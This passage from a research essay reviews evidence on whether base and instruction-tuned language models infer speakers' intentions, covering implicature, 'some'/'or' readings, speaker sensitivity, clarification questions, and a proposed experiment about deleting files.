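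But the same table contains evidence that the models don't respond only to the verb. With the verb held fixed, what John saw still changes the answer. In the 32B model, the difference is 33 percentage points after "thinks" and 58 points after "goes to get". However, all the passages come from 12 scenarios, so the models could be using some other pattern that these scenarios share.

The response to "thinks" may be partly sensible. A writer who knows that John is right would often choose "knows", so "thinks" is some evidence that he is wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in people, and its size was near the middle of the range for 41 open models. But what John had seen influenced people more than it did any of the models.

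In that study, only 14 of the 41 models were significantly sensitive to what the character had seen. The base version of OLMo-2 13B and its tuned versions tied for the best score, 74.5%, while people scored 82.7%. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with about 8 percentage points more accuracy, but instruction tuning was not a significant predictor. Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who tested many of the same model families, did find a modest improvement from tuning. Either way, much of the sensitivity comes from pretraining.

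### Modeling a writer and helping a person

A base model could estimate Tom's goal perfectly and still not help him. Its output would be a mixture over goals instead of readings, and for each goal it would predict what people write after such a request, which may not achieve the goal. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.96 to Tom wanting the drafts deleted, but a third of the replies in similar conversations are jokes, refusals or misunderstandings. Then only about 64% of its continuations would do what Tom wants, and the rest would be equally good predictions of text.

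The model also has to predict what the next writer will say, and that writer could be Tom adding a second message or a colleague who has misunderstood him. John's beliefs matter to a story in the same way, as facts about a character. The model can make these predictions without treating the current user's goal as the one to serve.

This objection shows that inferring a goal and acting on it are separate abilities, and that the training objective rewards only inference, to the extent that it helps prediction. It does not show that base models fail to infer intent. Andreas accepts something close to this distinction. Andreas presents text prediction as a starting point for systems that communicate with goals of their own, but says such systems would still need to connect an outside goal to the model's internal representation of intentions.

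### Implicature before and after tuning

Esther asks, "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies, "I have to work." Juan means no but doesn't say it. Linguists call this kind of implied meaning an implicature.

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested models on 600 exchanges of this kind. Each model scored the exchange twice, once followed by "which means no" and once by "which means yes". It was correct if it gave the right version a higher probability. The researchers used six prompt wordings and ran the test with and without solved examples.

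Without examples, the best model in each family of base models scored between 51.3% and 61.0%. Guessing would give 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. GPT-4 scored 81.8% without examples, and 86.5% when it had five examples and reasoned step by step. Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced an understanding of implicature, and that tuning on varied instructions was important.

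Two pairs of models allow a closer comparison. Cohere tuned its 52-billion-parameter base model to make Cohere-command, and OpenAI tuned the original GPT-3 to make text-davinci-001.

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Cohere 52B, base | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Cohere-command 52B | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| GPT-3 175B, base | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| text-davinci-001 | 72.3% | 74.5% |

With five examples, tuning added 10 points in the Cohere pair and 6 in the OpenAI pair, compared with 2 and 15 without examples. The zero-example scores therefore depend heavily on how well a model handles the format. Ruis and colleagues found that giving the examples random labels did not hurt the two tuned models in the table, so the examples mainly made the format clear. They suspect that Cohere-command without examples had badly balanced probabilities for "yes" and "no". Base models could have the same problem,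 since a strong preference for one answer can hide a model's correct response to meaning, as in the DUST continuation test.

Newer base models do much better. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test without examples and found that OLMo-2-7B scored 71.7% and OLMo-2-32B scored 75.5%. Qwen3 base models scored from 63.8% with 0.6 billion parameters to 69.5% with 4 billion. A base model with 7 billion parameters roughly matches text-davinci-001 and beats GPT-3, which is 25 times as large. So the near-chance scores of 2022 did not reflect a general limit of text prediction.

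However, these results may not show what models can learn from web text alone. Qwen3's pretraining data included text formatted as instructions, and the implicature dataset has been public since 2020, so newer models' training data could have included the exchanges with their answers.

### Explaining why a speaker chose those words

Yu and colleagues built a dataset, AltPrag, to test models on more than yes-or-no answers. Each item has two replies with about the same literal content. For example, when asked whether they are going to the gym, one speaker says, "Yes, I've been slacking off lately and need to catch up," and the other says, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" The model has to explain the intention behind one reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4o wrote 1,298 items, and three annotators accepted 650. Asking about each reply separately gave 1,300 questions.

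The researchers tested 22 models at different stages of training, and GPT-4.1 graded the explanations out of 10 against a reference. Base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged about 6. Scores rose after instruction tuning and generally reached 8 or more after preference training. In direct comparisons, the judge preferred the fully tuned OLMo-2-7B to its base version 89.2% of the time.

Yu and colleagues take the score of 6 as evidence of real ability in base models. But the scale has no chance level, so the score is hard to interpret without knowing how a fluent but irrelevant explanation would do. The rise after tuning is also ambiguous, because tuned models have a lot of practice at writing clear explanations, and OpenAI's tuned models produced both the references and the grades. The judge's scores correlated well with human ratings (0.65 to 0.85), but people also prefer well-written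 answers.

The 32B model is an exception to the pattern. The judge preferred the base version's explanation to the instruction-tuned version's in 56.7% of comparisons, and only preference training gave a clear improvement. The base models' prompt also helped them with the format by including a preamble and sample answers in the style of an assistant.

Explaining an intention is different from using it. Similarly, in the earlier tests, models' answers about ambiguity did not match their probabilities. A score of 6 out of 10 on AltPrag therefore adds little to the implicature results, which compare probabilities directly.

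### Indirect answers, "some" and "or"

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the newest comparison of training stages, shows that tuning can move different kinds of implicature in opposite directions. It used the exchanges tested by Ruis and colleagues and sentences such as "Some boys play". A listener usually concludes that not all the boys play, although "some" is literally true even if they all do. Similarly, "or" often implies "not both". The models answered from their probabilities, with four examples in the prompt and no reasoning.

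| Model and stage | Correct on indirect answers | "Some" read as "not all" | "Or" read as "not both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | 67.0% | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Olmo 3, after tuning on reasoning | 76.8% | 39.7% | 50.5% |
| Olmo 3, after preference training | 75.1% | 53.8% | 48.5% |
| Olmo 3, after final reinforcement learning | 74.7% | 32.1% | 42.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B, base | 69.8% | 43.6% | 31.3% |
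| OLMo-2-7B, fully tuned | 70.5% | 24.4% | 16.2% |

Tuning raised accuracy on indirect answers by 8 points in Olmo 3 and by less than 1 point in OLMo-2, so most of this ability was already present in the base models. Over the same stages, both models became more literal about "some" and "or". When developers instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the Olmo 3 base model, the "not all" reading of "some" became slightly or much more common (78% to 95%, depending on the tasks). Whether tuning makes a model more literal therefore depends on the training recipe.

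When a colleague says "some of the tests failed", they usually mean that not all of them did. The sentence also allows the literal reading, under which all of them may have failed, so that reading is not an error. In this respect, the base version of Olmo 3 is closer than the tuned one to the way people normally talk.

Reasoning had a similar effect in a tuned model, Qwen3-8B. Kou and colleagues cut its reasoning short at different points and made it answer. The share of everyday "not all" readings rose from 35.8% to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end, so a literal final answer doesn't mean the everyday reading was never available.

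All these tests are limited as evidence of intent inference because a model could pass them by tracking only how people usually use the words. For example, nearly everyone who replies to an invitation with "I have to work" means no. Ruis and colleagues found no sign that simple word cues gave away the answers, so the ability involves more than vocabulary, but it could still be knowledge of what speakers typically mean.

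### Who is speaking

People adjust their inferences to the speaker. They normally infer from "the tall cup" that there is a shorter one nearby. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) describes an experiment in which listeners drew this kind of inference from an ordinary speaker, but not from one who misnamed objects, added needless detail, and had been described by the experimenters as having an impairment that affects language. The second speaker's choice of words did not seem deliberate.

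*When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test for language models. Two speakers give instructions for building with colored blocks, and both sometimes leave out a color or a number. Pragmatic Pia does this only when the missing detail matches the previous structure. With Literal Lisa, the missing detail matches in only 4 of 12 incomplete instructions. The model learns this difference from feedback after each structure.

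Three tuned models, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, rated their confidence from 1 to 4. When instructions were complete, their ratings were the same for both speakers. When instructions were incomplete, their ratings were lower for Lisa than for the other speaker, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1 and Gemini had therefore learned to lower their confidence with Lisa only when she left something out.

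Comparable evidence for base models is missing. The models in *PILAPS* (2026), a test of implied meaning in English and Chinese, were all instruction-tuned. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models usually get the direction of a social inference right but misjudge its strength, and that asking them to consider both alternative wordings and the speaker's knowledge reduced this error in every model tested. It did not cover smaller or open models, which researchers can most easily compare before and after tuning.

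The evidence that base models are sensitive to particular people is indirect. TruthfulQA shows that the apparent writer affects their output, and the false-belief tests show that a character's knowledge does too. In AmbiBench, davinci could use examples to identify an intended task, but every prompt came from the same anonymous source. No one seems to have given a base model the same ambiguous words from speakers with different goals and measured whether its interpretation changed.

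Base models have a stronger record of separating what a speaker says from what they want. Recent ones interpret roughly 70% to 75% of indirect answers correctly, and Olmo 3's usual reading of "some" goes beyond the literal meaning. Base models therefore meet this condition for typical speakers. GPT-5.1 partly dropped the usual inference with Lisa, but nobody has shown that base models can do so when a particular speaker doesn't intend it.

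### Acting on the remaining doubt

A listener who has inferred what someone probably wants still has to decide whether to act or ask. Bila and colleagues measured this decision in a second version of the game. A correct structure earned 10 points, an incorrect one lost 10, and each question deducted 5. If the chance of guessing correctly is p, guessing earns 20p − 10 on average, while asking earns 5 if the model uses the answer correctly. Asking is therefore better when p is below 0.75. Once the speakers' habits are clear, the best strategy is to ask Lisa about every incomplete instruction and never ask Pia.

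None of the models did this. Each speaker gave 12 incomplete instructions, and Gemini asked Pia 11.75 questions on average and Lisa 12, so it wasted almost 59 points with Pia. Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. GPT-5.1, whose confidence had changed the most between speakers, asked Lisa no questions. Always guessing the usual way would lose 40 points on Lisa's incomplete instructions, while asking every time would gain 60. The people who asked questions did so on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia, even though they never received an answer.

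These are tuned models, and tuned models in other studies also seldom asked for clarification when a question was ambiguous. There is even less reason to expect a base model to ask when it should, because its training loss doesn't account for how bad a mistake would be. In Tom's case, the posterior of 0.96 leaves a 4% chance of deleting the wrong files. If that would be 100 times as bad as the annoyance of a question, asking is better whenever the chance of error is above 1%, as it is here. A base model will produce a question about as often as people do in similar text, whatever is at stake for Tom. If writers in its training data asked more often before irreversible actions, it may copy that pattern, but the loss doesn't separately favor asking when a mistake would be worse.

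### A test with the words held fixed

The missing experiment on speakers would be easy to run on base models. Every prompt would describe both people, with Maria short of disk space and Tom wanting to keep only the final version of his report. The prompts would differ only in whether Maria or Tom says "Delete the old files." The experimenter would then compare two follow-ups, one about deleting the replaced drafts and one about deleting files that nobody had opened for years:

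[log P(drafts|Tom) − log P(unopened|Tom)] − [log P(drafts|Maria) − log P(unopened|Maria)]

A general preference for one follow-up cancels out, as in Kamath and colleagues' scope experiment. A model that used only the frequency of each reading would score zero. An ideal listener would score log₂(27 × 36), or 9.9 bits, with the invented numbers from the start of this section and follow-ups that each fit only one reading.

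A positive score could still come from an association between Tom and drafts. To rule this out, the experimenter could add earlier messages in which Tom always calls drafts "drafts" and uses "old files" for files that nobody opens. These messages would pair Tom with drafts more often, so an association would raise the score. An ideal listener would conclude that Tom would have said "drafts" if he had meant them, so its score would fall to about 4 bits, given the probabilities used earlier for this habit.
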